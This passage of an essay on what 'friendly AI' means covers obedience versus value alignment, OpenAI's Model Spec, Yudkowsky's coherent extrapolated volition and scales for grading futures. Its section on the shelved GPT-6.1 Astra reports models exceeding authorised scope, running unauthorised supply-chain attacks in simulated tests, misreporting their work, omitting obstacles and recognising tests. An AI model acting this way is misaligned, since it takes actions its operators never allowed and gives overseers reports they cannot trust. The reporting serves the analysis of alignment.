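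Symbiosis also makes mistakes harder to fix. A system that resists a tyrant's attempts to change its goals may also resist an engineer who has found an error in them. An obedient system would let the engineer correct the error, but a tyrant could change its goals in the same way. Which is safer depends on whether the operators or the system's values are more likely to go wrong.

Even without a tyrant, obedient AI might also fall well short of producing a flourishing future. If every company and campaign group had an obedient system, one group could use it to argue for stricter safety rules while another used the same model to argue against them. Biologists could use it to design vaccines and terrorists could use it to design pathogens, so the result would depend partly on whether attack or defence is easier. Some problems, such as the suffering of wild animals, may get little attention from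 anyone.

People could ask an obedient AGI to work on these problems and to help them think about which problems matter, as optimists can point out, but someone has to want to ask and has to put enough resources into the work. Soares's 100 percent chance of utopia doesn't contradict this, because he was talking about a superintelligence aimed at humanity's ideal objectives, not an AI that does what its operators ask.

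### Obedience with limits

In practice, developers don't ask for total obedience. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which "defines how we want our AI models to behave" (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). The October 2025 version (*Model Spec*, 2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, including a "chain of command" for deciding between conflicting instructions. A model that is supposed to do what people want needs to know whose wishes take priority, for example when a furniture shop tells its chatbot to discuss only furniture and a customer asks it for tax advice.

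This is mainly the obedience reading, with a ranking of whom to obey. But OpenAI also sets out "red-line principles", which it introduces by calling human safety and human rights paramount to its mission. The 2025 announcement likewise committed to letting people customise the models, with guardrails against real harm. A model that followed all this would do most of what its users asked but refuse to help the violent man find his former wife.

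OpenAI also shares part of Friederich's concern about power. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company writes that it doesn't want the benefits or control of AI to be "concentrated in the hands of a few". Giving many people access spreads the benefits more than the control, since OpenAI still writes the chain of command and can revise it.

### Friendly by design, and the case of GPT-6.1 Astra

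On the design reading, an AI is friendly if its developers built it by a method they believe ensures friendliness. The weakness of this reading is that a written standard doesn't guarantee that a model will meet it, and even a mathematical proof of friendliness could contain a mistake, as Holden Karnofsky has pointed out. Some early critics used "Friendly AI" in this sense, as the name of Yudkowsky's approach. The LessWrong post quotes one of them, Mark Waser, complaining that the approach relied on a "totally new and untested basket" for all of humanity's eggs. His complaint makes more sense if "Friendly AI" means a method than if it means AI that benefits people.

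Today's developers rely on training and testing rather than proofs, and they sometimes reject a model because of test results. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also fell short in how it reported its work to users, and in some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

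According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. But it would press on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain said that balancing the two remains difficult. If a boss asks an assistant to buy a plane ticket and the company card doesn't work, a lazy assistant gives up, and an overeager one borrows a colleague's card. Both let the boss down, so training a system to try harder at what its operators want can make it less obedient in another way.

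Tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, described the model as the company's "most aligned model". In one of OpenAI's tests, which gave models a difficult or impossible task, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite pattern in simulated cybersecurity tasks, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that the target relies on) in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes it concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

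The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. The figures therefore don't show how often the released product would do this, but they do show that a model can score perfectly on one test of obedience and poorly on another.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI kept the underlying model for future versions and planned to train it with rewards for correct behaviour. In November 2026 OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems, after a brief pause, with their internet access cut off. Cutting off access makes the systems less risky during training,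 as confinement does for an oracle, but it doesn't change their goals.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz suspects that the similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground on alignment, because a model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than elsewhere.

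## By what standard an outcome is good

Writers on alignment often use "good" without defining it, and some do so deliberately. LessWrong's definition of alignment, for example, leaves "good" as a placeholder. This lets people who disagree about ethics work together on problems that arise on any ethical view, such as how to keep a system's goal stable when the system rewrites its own code.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) compared choosing what a superintelligence should do to explaining why you want to fly to London, and solving the technical problems to explaining how a Boeing 747 works. He thought researchers mostly needed to work on the technical problems, and that arguing about what the superintelligence should do was a pleasant distraction. But he also warned that a project could solve every technical problem and still fail at the last step, by giving a superintelligence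 the wrong thing to do.

An engineer can improve an AI without knowing what future it will lead to, but she can't promise that people will like that future. Anyone who claims that a friendly AI would produce good outcomes is making such a promise. Two people can both believe the claim while picturing very different futures, and each may think the other's would be a disaster.

### Three futures

Philosophers have proposed several standards for a good outcome. The differences between them are easiest to see in particular cases, so here are three imagined futures:

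- *Bliss.* A machine stimulates everyone's brain so that they feel intense pleasure all day. They do nothing else and never want to stop.
- *Care.* People live in comfortable homes with their families. A machine decides where they work, what they eat and whom they marry, and they are content with its decisions.
- *The solved world.* Machines do everything better than people can, so no problem is left that needs human effort.

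The idea of a solved world comes from Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), which asks what would give life meaning if people developed superintelligence safely and used it well. Most earlier utopias were less extreme. People in them still fall ill and die, but everyone has good, free health care, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* explains.

Reviewing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains the book's distinction between *shallow redundancy*, where machines do all the paid work, and *deep redundancy*, where people also have little practical reason to do anything for themselves. People would not need to go to the gym if tiny robots could exercise their muscles while they slept, or to study French if an AI could edit the language into their brains. Some things would stay scarce even then. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025)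 gives the example of coming first in a contest, which not everyone can do.

### Pleasure, preferences and lists

The simplest standard is hedonism, on which an outcome is good to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. A hedonist should regard Bliss as close to the best possible future. Care and the solved world could also be very good, but only because of how the people in them feel.

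Many people find it hard to accept hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing worth having. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked, and argued that people would have reason to refuse it because they care about more than how their lives feel. A hedonist can reply that people might refuse only because they are attached to the life they know. Someone who learned that her whole life had come from such a machine might well choose to stay in it. This reply weakens Nozick's argument, but it doesn't show that hedonism is true.

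Another standard, common in economics, is whether people get what they prefer. AI researchers often use something like it. According to LessWrong, the computer scientist Stuart Russell coined the term "value alignment problem" for the task of aligning an AI's preferences with human ones. On this standard, Bliss is bad if people don't want it. Most people might refuse it beforehand, but the machine changes what they want, so everyone would want to continue afterwards. If the later preferences count, an AI can make almost any outcome good by this standard by making people like it.

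Being cared for raises the same problem, because people who have never made decisions may not miss making them. Yudkowsky mentions *With Folded Hands*, a science-fiction story in which robots protect people from pain and distress but disregard their liberty. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he writes that his most painful memories are of people acting on his behalf because they thought they knew better. He imagines a beneficial superintelligence that sets up better rules for the world, fades into the background, and disappears once nobody needs it.

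Yudkowsky's quiet superintelligence may not satisfy the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that concern for human freedom gives people strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. On one old view of freedom, you are unfree if someone could overrule you whenever they liked, even if they never do. On that view, people would be unfree for as long as the superintelligence kept the power to step in.

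Someone who objects to Care in this way probably thinks freedom is good whether or not people want or enjoy it. Philosophers call this kind of theory an *objective list* theory. The lists typically include knowledge, friendship and achievement as well as pleasure. Bliss does badly by this standard because it offers only pleasure, and Care does badly on freedom.

Achievement makes the solved world harder to judge. Suppose a woman spends ten years finding a cure that an AI could have given her in a second. She has worked hard and learned a lot, but her work has saved no one. Hammerton explains that she would lack something the philosopher Thaddeus Metz considers necessary for a meaningful life, an orientation towards the good that produces value. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good, which people in the solved world could do better than anyone can now. He also suggests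 that an AI could design absorbing challenges for people, and that great pleasure and beauty might make up for any lost meaning. Arena Magazine mentions another of his suggestions, that a friend could give you a purpose by needing you personally to do something.

The last suggestion seems the most promising, since a machine could give a better speech at your sister's wedding but still wouldn't be her brother. But as Hammerton points out, Bostrom doesn't say how to weigh one kind of value against another. Even if pleasure and achievement are both on the list, we still don't know how much pleasure would make up for a life without achievements.

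A list may also leave something out. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine that human psychology has 245 components and that programmers give an AI rough copies of the first ten. The AI would then ignore the other 235, and might protect people from harm by restricting their liberty.

### Reflection and moral truth

One could ask what people would endorse if they knew the relevant facts and thought carefully, instead of writing a list. By this standard, Bliss is good only if people would choose it while their judgement was still their own. Nobody knows in advance what they would conclude about Care or the solved world, and they might not all agree.

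A commenter in the LessWrong thread *What's special about a fantastic outcome?* proposes a version of this test. A friendly AI creates James+, who is smarter than James but shares his values. James lives with James+ in a simulation until he agrees that James+ is an improved version of himself. James+ then does the same with James++, and so on until the AI can make no more improvements. The final James compares the AI's world with the alternatives, and the AI repeats the process for everyone else. The outcome counts as excellent if most of these final versions think the world is about the best the AI could have made.

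One worry is that small changes add up, so James might approve of each successor's successor and still be appalled by the hundredth. Another commenter points out that an unfriendly AI would try to look friendly in any such test.

Some philosophers think an outcome can be good or bad regardless of what anyone would conclude about it. If there are such moral truths, a superintelligence might discover and act on them. If hedonism is true, for example, it might build Bliss even if everyone objected. Nobody can use this standard to judge the three futures without knowing what the moral truths are.

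Yudkowsky replies that if a moral argument would persuade every human who heard it with an open mind, reflection would lead people to it anyway. But humans might never be able to recognise some moral truths. People would then have no way to tell an AI that had found such a truth from an AI that had made a terrible mistake.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is an attempt to make reflective endorsement a goal for an AI. He introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*, because Fred would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was.

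For humanity as a whole, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. **Start with everyone alive.** The AI models the minds of all living people, because the programmers don't deserve a bigger say than anyone else.
2. **Add knowledge and thinking time.** Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week of thought.
3. **Add the changes people want in themselves.** Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become less hateful. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the murder, it isn't part of his volition.
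4. **Let the modelled people influence each other.** People form their values partly by talking and living together, so the AI doesn't extrapolate each person alone.
5. **Look for agreement.** The AI acts where the resulting wishes support each other, and leaves options open where it can't predict what people would decide.

Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as on how many people hold them, so a weak, confused preference held by 60 percent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. Yudkowsky names three things that can weaken a wish: *spread* (the AI can't predict it), *muddle* (it contradicts itself), and *distance* (the person's present self would find it hard to understand).

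The AI should also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should stop or ask a programmer rather than guess.

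CEV is meant only as a starting point. Its first task is to work out what humanity would want to replace it with, which could be another AI, a constitution or nothing. Yudkowsky changed his mind while writing and decided that the rules for weighing agreement might not belong in the first version.

### The case for starting from everyone's wishes

*Why We Need Friendly AI* supports this kind of approach with a historical example. If the ancient Greeks had built superintelligent machines and given them Greek values as a final goal, the machines might have preserved slavery forever. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that present values are presumably also far from perfect, so the machines need room for moral progress. The paper suggests using an algorithm to work out what our values would be if we knew more and were wiser.

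The example works only if the changes since ancient Greece really were progress. People at the end of any long change in values tend to approve of it, because they judge it by the values they ended up with. The abolition of slavery is still a strong case of progress, since enslaved people had good reason to object to their enslavement at the time.

Yudkowsky argues for including everyone without relying on history. He asks what advice you would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake. You would want them to ask what they would think if they knew more, and to include the rest of the world, rather than install their present values. They would want you to do the same, so he proposes that everyone follow that advice.

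### Objections to CEV

The result of CEV may depend on details of the procedure. Suppose Maria would become a socialist if she read Marx before Hayek, and a libertarian if she read Hayek first. The AI could treat her politics as unpredictable, but if most people are like Maria, very little agreement will be left. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures might settle on different results, and he doesn't mind as long as each one is "a Nice Place To Live". But judging whether they are all nice requires a standard other than CEV.

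People's wishes might also fail to converge. Yudkowsky expects some disagreements to disappear because they rest on factual mistakes. He also thinks hatreds tend to cancel out while kindness adds up. For example, Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, but Gandhi's love for everyone is compatible with Martin Luther King's. This is a hopeful guess, and two people who love everyone can still disagree about abortion. If it turns out that humanity wants nothing coherent, he says the AI should report that and shut down safely. That would avoid a disaster but leave people without a standard for judging outcomes.

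Even a coherent result could be cruel. Yudkowsky considers a world in which 80 percent of people remain selfish after extrapolation. This majority might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since that wouldn't harm the majority's own members. He calls this "a real possibility" but refuses to add a bill of rights, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

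He suggests that a *Last Judge*, a broad-minded person with an off switch, might look at the predicted outcome and say yes or no. But a good future may look horrifying. Many Americans in 1800 would have been appalled by interracial marriage in 2000, and a Last Judge from that time might have pressed the switch.

Boyles and Joaquin (2020), in *Why friendly AIs won't be that friendly*, reply to Muehlhauser and Bostrom. They argue that programmers would have to specify endlessly many "if we knew more" conditions, and would struggle to say what the more ideal values are. They also see a gap between those conditions and the values that are supposed to follow from them.

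The first criticism is weaker against an AI that can understand people in general. You can often tell, without listing every possible situation, that a friend would have wanted to know something. Yudkowsky agrees that ordinary programming would be hopeless. The gap is a more serious problem, because even a perfect prediction of what wiser people would want doesn't prove that what they want is good. Yudkowsky partly accepts this, writing that a CEV would have "no moral authority". He defends it mainly as a fair way to choose what a superintelligence does.

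### Who counts

Under any of these standards, whether an outcome is good can depend on whose lives count. Suppose an AI changes farming so that each of 8 billion people gains 10 points of wellbeing, while each of 80 billion farm animals loses 2. Total wellbeing rises by 80 billion points if only people count, but falls by 80 billion if the animals count equally.

Wild animals raise a different question because many of them suffer without human involvement. The Bayesian Investor blog's *Book review* (2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines an advanced civilisation arriving on Earth and insisting on preserving its natural ecosystem, including predators such as human psychopaths. People would be horrified to hear this, yet many want to preserve nature for other animals in much the same way.

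Counting future people can also reverse a verdict. Suppose an AI could end all deaths from disease and ageing now, but waiting twenty years would lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so up to 1.2 billion people could die because of the wait. Among the 8 billion people alive today, the lower extinction risk would prevent only 80 million expected deaths, so waiting looks much worse than acting now. If a trillion people would live later provided humanity survives, the same reduction in risk would save 10 billion expected lives, and waiting looks much better. Some philosophers reject the second calculation because they think people who never exist haven't lost anything.

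Under CEV, future people and animals have no direct say and matter only as far as the extrapolated wishes of living humans include them. Yudkowsky would use those wishes to decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He also thinks people may one day see keeping chimpanzees in cages as a crime. But if the extrapolated wishes include no concern for chimpanzees, CEV has no other way to protect them.

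He rejects extrapolating each individual separately, partly because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, so an AI that followed only the baby's own volition might turn it into a strange "super-infant". He also argues that a collective procedure can later hand decisions to individuals, while an individual procedure could never switch back to a collective one.

Digital minds would make it even harder to decide who gets a vote. *Why We Need Friendly AI* notes that AIs could copy themselves until they outnumbered humans. Giving every conscious copy an equal vote could let whoever made the most copies win, but if none had a vote, people might ignore the suffering of billions of digital minds. Some digital minds might appear during the extrapolation itself, since a detailed enough model of a person could be conscious. Yudkowsky suggests requiring the models to be unconscious, but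 worries that this could bias the results.

Arena Magazine complains that Bostrom's book doesn't discuss how nonhumans would fare in the solved world, although most of that world's inhabitants might not be biological. Whether humans still have a purpose might seem a fairly minor question to such beings.

### Judging whether mistakes can still be corrected

Since any of these choices could be wrong, one might judge a future partly by whether people in it can still find and correct their mistakes. The philosopher William MacAskill develops this idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He uses "viatopia" to mean an intermediate stage at which society is on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still see that a good education will keep her options open.

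MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, choosing an ideal society and aiming for it. Past utopias often look dreadful to later generations, and he expects ours would too. He also contrasts it with "protopianism", solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks protopianism would not be enough during a transition to superintelligence, when many huge problems would arrive together. People would then have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow down to become wiser first.

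To describe a viatopia, MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of *primary goods*, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society's equivalents might include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars, and a very low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill adds that a society should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time. The *long reflection*, which he and Toby Ord proposed earlier, is one version of a viatopia, in which humanity first makes itself safe and then debates what a flourishing society would be.

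Bliss fails this test even if hedonism is true, because nobody in it would ever reconsider. Nobody there complains either, so waiting for complaints isn't enough. Care might pass if people could take back control of their decisions and still knew how to make them. But after three generations without practice, a legal right to choose might be of little use. The solved world has the wealth and knowledge, so whether it passes would depend on whether people there still thought for themselves when a machine could always do it better.

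Viatopia still requires a theory of the good. Judging whether a society is on track for a near-best future, or whether the better arguments are winning, requires some idea of what "better" means. According to Brobin's (2026) summary of the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill argues that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target. If so, a society could keep thousands of options open and still miss it. The approach does offer some practical guidance that people with different theories can share, because a hedonist and a defender of objective lists can both see the value of avoiding nuclear war while they disagree about what is good.

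MacAskill's conditions can also conflict. He wants many futures to remain possible, but he also wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the system. A society that stops a faction from seizing power has closed off the future that faction wanted. Stopping the faction seems right, but it requires a judgement about which options are worth keeping.

One reader who replied to Forethought's newsletter worried that the public would have too little will to slow down before people made irreversible changes. Another asked whether society should aim for viatopia "all the way down" and never treat any answer about how to live as final. Such a society could keep correcting its mistakes, but it would have to turn down some good things that can't be undone, such as sending settlers to galaxies too far to call them back from.

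## Scales and thresholds for grading outcomes

People who agree about what makes an outcome good can still disagree about how good a particular outcome is. Writers on AI mean very different things by an "okay" future, and much of the difference comes from what they treat as zero and as the top of the scale.

I'll test the scales below on a future called *Long Earth*, in which humans thrive on Earth for a million years and the rest of the reachable universe stays empty. Most people would be delighted to learn this would happen, but it is a nearly total failure on some of the scales.

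### Zero and 100 percent

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives the most exact scale. Zero is extinction, meaning that humans die out and no morally valuable successor replaces them. One is a "best feasible future", at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future above 0.9 is near-best, or a *eutopia*, and one above 0.5 is "mostly great". Futures worse than extinction get negative numbers.

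The numbers in between come from gambles. Suppose you could have some future X for certain, or take a gamble that gives you a best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. The value of X is the *p* at which the two options are equally good:

V(X) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

So anyone who gives Long Earth a value of 0.3 should prefer a gamble with a 31 percent chance of a best feasible future and a 69 percent chance of extinction to the certainty of Long Earth. Many people will find that hard to accept, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their low scores for wonderful futures are not intuitively obvious. The method also leaves out some moral views, such as those that hold that some outcomes can't be compared.

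The top of this scale depends on forecasts as well as ethics. Suppose the best physically possible future is ten times better than the one humanity would reach with one-in-10,000 luck. The one-in-10,000 future would score 1 on this scale but 0.1 on a scale that ends at the physical limit. "Potential value" could refer to the top of either scale.

### Seven grades from utopia to dystopia

Soares and his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger use seven grades to rate outcomes across the whole region that humanity could reach before cosmic expansion or the borders of an advanced alien civilisation stopped it.

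| Grade | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak utopia | Less than 95%, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations |
| Pretty good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 |
| Conscious meh | Worse than that, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
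| Unconscious meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but short of the worst |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

Only the top grade is defined by a percentage. If the best possible minds could have lives a thousand times better than the best human ones, a weak utopia might contain as little as 0.1 percent of the potential value. Two people could therefore both predict "utopia" and expect very different futures. When a reader asked which definition of value to use, Bensinger said people should use their own, so their answers also reflect their ethics.

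Bensinger rounded Soares's figures and used "~0" for anything under half a percent, so Soares's 100 percent chance of utopia with an ideally directed superintelligence does not rule out a small chance of another outcome.

If humans never build a superintelligence, Soares gave a 50 percent chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower them, and a 30 percent chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would. That leaves a 20 percent chance that humans keep control of their part of the universe. He described his numbers as rough and unstable guesses. Most of this estimate is about aliens, so someone who thinks humans are alone in the reachable universe would need a new estimate. Soares would probably still prefer a friendly superintelligence in that case, because he thinks it would be much better than people at working out what the future should be.

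### What counts as okay

Yudkowsky used a lower threshold in a prediction market about how AGI might turn out okay. He counted an outcome as okay if it achieved at least 20 percent of the attainable value and people alive at the time didn't die or suffer some other awful fate. If an AI killed everyone and then created a civilisation with 90 percent of the attainable value, the outcome would meet the first condition but fail the second.

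One critic asked why it was okay for an AI to leave humans 20 percent of the galaxies but not 0.00002 percent. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of galaxies within reach at 20 billion, so the smaller share would be 4,000 galaxies, which would presumably feel wonderful. Another reader thought it was misleading to warn that AI would probably end badly for humans if "badly" included hundreds of galaxies full of people.

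Yudkowsky replied that his threshold was arbitrary and personal. Given how bad things looked, he would grab an outcome above about 20 percent, but keep looking for a better one if the figure was much lower. This is a sensible rule for when to stop searching for a better plan, but it doesn't show that people would be unhappy with 4,000 galaxies.

A defender of the threshold asked how you would feel if your life could have been a million times better, but someone had decided for you that both versions were good enough. Another person imagined playing Russian roulette while holding a lottery ticket. Surviving without winning the lottery is an okay outcome.

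If value grows in proportion to the share of galaxies, going from a millionth of them to a fifth gains about 200,000 times as much value as going from nothing to a millionth. Hardly anyone feels that avoiding human extinction matters so little by comparison.

Bostrom calls an outcome "OK" if it avoids existential catastrophe, meaning either premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. His rule of thumb, *Maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome. According to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), this would be a good rule if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to the best. People who think the outcome depends entirely on alignment often picture the future this way.

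Bostrom expects two such groups because a good enough civilisation might keep improving until it was nearly ideal, much as a planet's gravity captures anything that comes close enough. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator could learn what was good and not care. Different factions might also divide up space. If one faction used 30 percent of the resources superbly and the others wasted theirs, the future would achieve about 30 percent of its potential value, which is neither worthless nor near-best. This seems a strong objection because it doesn't require anything as unusual as an immortal dictator.

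Surveys of AI researchers tend to use vaguer scales. AI Impacts, a research group, asks about five categories, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". A researcher who picks "extremely good" might be imagining a cure for cancer or a civilisation spread over a billion galaxies, so nobody can convert the answer into a share of potential value.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, splits the value of the future into two parts:

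EV = S × F

S, for *Surviving*, is the chance of avoiding a future of roughly zero value this century, for example through extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI. F, for *Flourishing*, is the average value of the future if people do avoid it, as a share of the best feasible future. MacAskill illustrates this with an 80 percent chance of surviving and 10 percent for flourishing, which are close to his own views:

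| Case | S | F | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% | – |
| Perfect survival | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2 points |
| Perfect flourishing | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72 points |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92 points |

This comparison calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying the chance of survival by flourishing, the percentage of the best achievable value that we reach if we survive. If survival starts at 80 percent and flourishing at 10 percent, raising flourishing to 100 percent gains 36 times as much value as raising survival to 100 percent. Raising flourishing from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. The ratio rises to 361 if survival and flourishing start at 95 and 5 percent, and to 9,801 if they start at 99 and 1 percent.

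Other starting values reverse the result. Suppose humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving, about what MIRI expects without government intervention, and survivors would achieve 95 percent of the potential value. Perfect flourishing would then gain half a point, and perfect survival 85.5 points. In general, perfect flourishing gains more than perfect survival whenever S is higher than F, even if both are low.

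The model doesn't show how much anyone can do about either problem. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his approach is that flourishing may be hard to influence, and he claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority. He also argues for working on flourishing because a world that only just escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated, so the future that people save by preventing extinction may be worse than average.

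The two aims can conflict. Forethought imagines a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 percent to zero, but would also make society more authoritarian and lower the value of the future by 5 percent for good. If the future would otherwise be worth 1, the change in expected value is:

(1.00 − 0.99) × 1 + 1.00 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

The first term is the gain from a better chance of survival, and the second is the loss from a worse future. Under maxipok, only the first term counts, so the world government is the better choice, even though it makes the future worse on average.

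### Why a near-best future may be a narrow target

MacAskill's low figure for flourishing rests on the claim that few of the futures people might reach are anywhere near the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill test this claim on a *common-sense utopia*. In it, a hundred billion happy people live on Earth, or beyond it if they choose, and are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

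A society like this could still have a serious moral flaw that nobody in it noticed. Its digital minds might be people's property, for example, and much worse off than they could have been. It might also ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural, much as most countries ban most recreational drugs today.

Often no choice is safe under every moral view. Settling other star systems could be a catastrophe under some environmentalist views, but under other views, leaving them empty would waste most of the possible value.

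Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with serious wrongs, such as slavery, that often weren't obvious even to the victims. They think factory farming is a similarly serious wrong today. Many people with other moral views also condemn the present. An opponent of abortion sees over 70 million wrongful deaths a year, and a socialist sees extreme inequality. These views can't all be right, but the history shows that a society can accept something terrible.

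To show how one flaw could ruin a future, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest multiplying several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.9 on each of five factors is worth 0.59. If one of those scores drops to 0.1, the value falls to 0.07, although the average score is still 0.74.

If the five scores are random and independent, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9 percent of them is worth about 0.48.

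The model depends heavily on multiplying the scores. Someone who thought that great happiness could make up for a lack of diversity would add them instead, and the future with one bad score would still score 0.74. The factors may also not be independent, because a society wise enough to get one right is probably more likely to get the others right.

The claim about narrowness also assumes that nobody is trying much harder than today to bring about the best outcomes, whatever those are. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares aiming for those outcomes to building aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers aim for them. A friendly AI that aimed at the good would be making this kind of effort. A narrow target is therefore a reason to doubt that a near-best future will happen by itself, but it doesn't refute the claim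 about friendly AI. It does mean that the AI's idea of the good would have to be very accurate.

### Whether value has an upper bound

How few outcomes count as good depends largely on whether more resources always allow much more value. On a *linear* view, twice as many galaxies used equally well are twice as good. A perfect society that filled the Milky Way and left everything else empty would then achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

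On a linear view, even a civilisation that filled every galaxy could do badly, because some uses of resources may be far better than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. They suspect he was exaggerating, but they think other kinds of minds might have experiences far better than any human's. If so, a universe full of happy people would miss most of the value it could have had.

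Linear views have an unpleasant consequence. Suppose you can choose between a common-sense utopia around one star and a gamble with a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and a 99.999 percent chance of extinction. On a linear view, the gamble is much better, because one star is a tiny part of the reachable universe.

One way to avoid this is to put an upper bound on value, so that each addition to an already wonderful future counts for less. A simple example is:

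v(x) = x / (x + 1)

Here *x* is the amount of good, counted in common-sense utopias that each fill one star system. One such utopia is worth 0.5, nine are worth 0.9, and no number is worth more than 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that near-best futures are not easy to reach on most scales with an upper limit, although this example makes them look easy.

If the bound applies to the whole universe, distant alien civilisations may already have created a great deal of value. Whatever humans add is then a step along the curve so small that the curve is almost straight over it, so in practice the view becomes linear again. The view also makes the value of what people do today depend on how many happy aliens there are, which seems absurd.

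If the bound applies only to the difference that humanity makes, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad. If a civilisation fills all of the roughly 10^22 star systems within reach, and one part in 10^22 of what it creates is bad, it creates one star system's worth of bad things. The same share of the world's wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent.

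- *Separately:* the good is worth almost 1 and the bad is worth −0.5, so the total is just under 0.5, and this future doesn't quite count as mostly great.
- *Jointly:* subtracting the bad from the good first leaves almost 10^22 star systems' worth of good, so the total is almost 1.

Only joint counting makes a near-best future easy to reach, but it has an odd consequence of its own. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness to give a total of zero, adding a common-sense utopia around one more star would raise the total to 0.5, the threshold for "mostly great". It is hard to believe that one star could make so much difference to a universe with that much misery.

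Torturing ten times as many people is plausibly ten times as bad, even if ten times as many happy people isn't ten times as good. If goodness has a low upper bound and badness has no limit, the worst feasible future could be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best is good. Forethought points out that even a minuscule chance of such a future would then make human survival bad on average. Most people who put a bound on value because they love ordinary happy lives would not want to accept that conclusion.

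Someone unsure which view is right might want to average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three equally probable views. On all three, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1.

| View | Common-sense utopia | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|
| No bounds | 0.0001 | −1 |
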